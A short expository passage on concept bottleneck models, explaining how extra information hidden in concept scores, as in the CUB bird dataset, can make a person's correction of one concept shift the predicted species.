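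The same applies to extra information in a concept bottleneck model. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some of it can be harmless if the list of concepts is incomplete, as it is for CUB, but argue that researchers should find out where it comes from before crediting the concepts. The extra information matters most when people correct the model. Someone who changes "curved beak" from no to yes after looking at a bird is describing only the beak. If the network has learned to treat that score as evidence for a particular species, the correction pushes the prediction towards that species, whatever the rest of the bird looks like.
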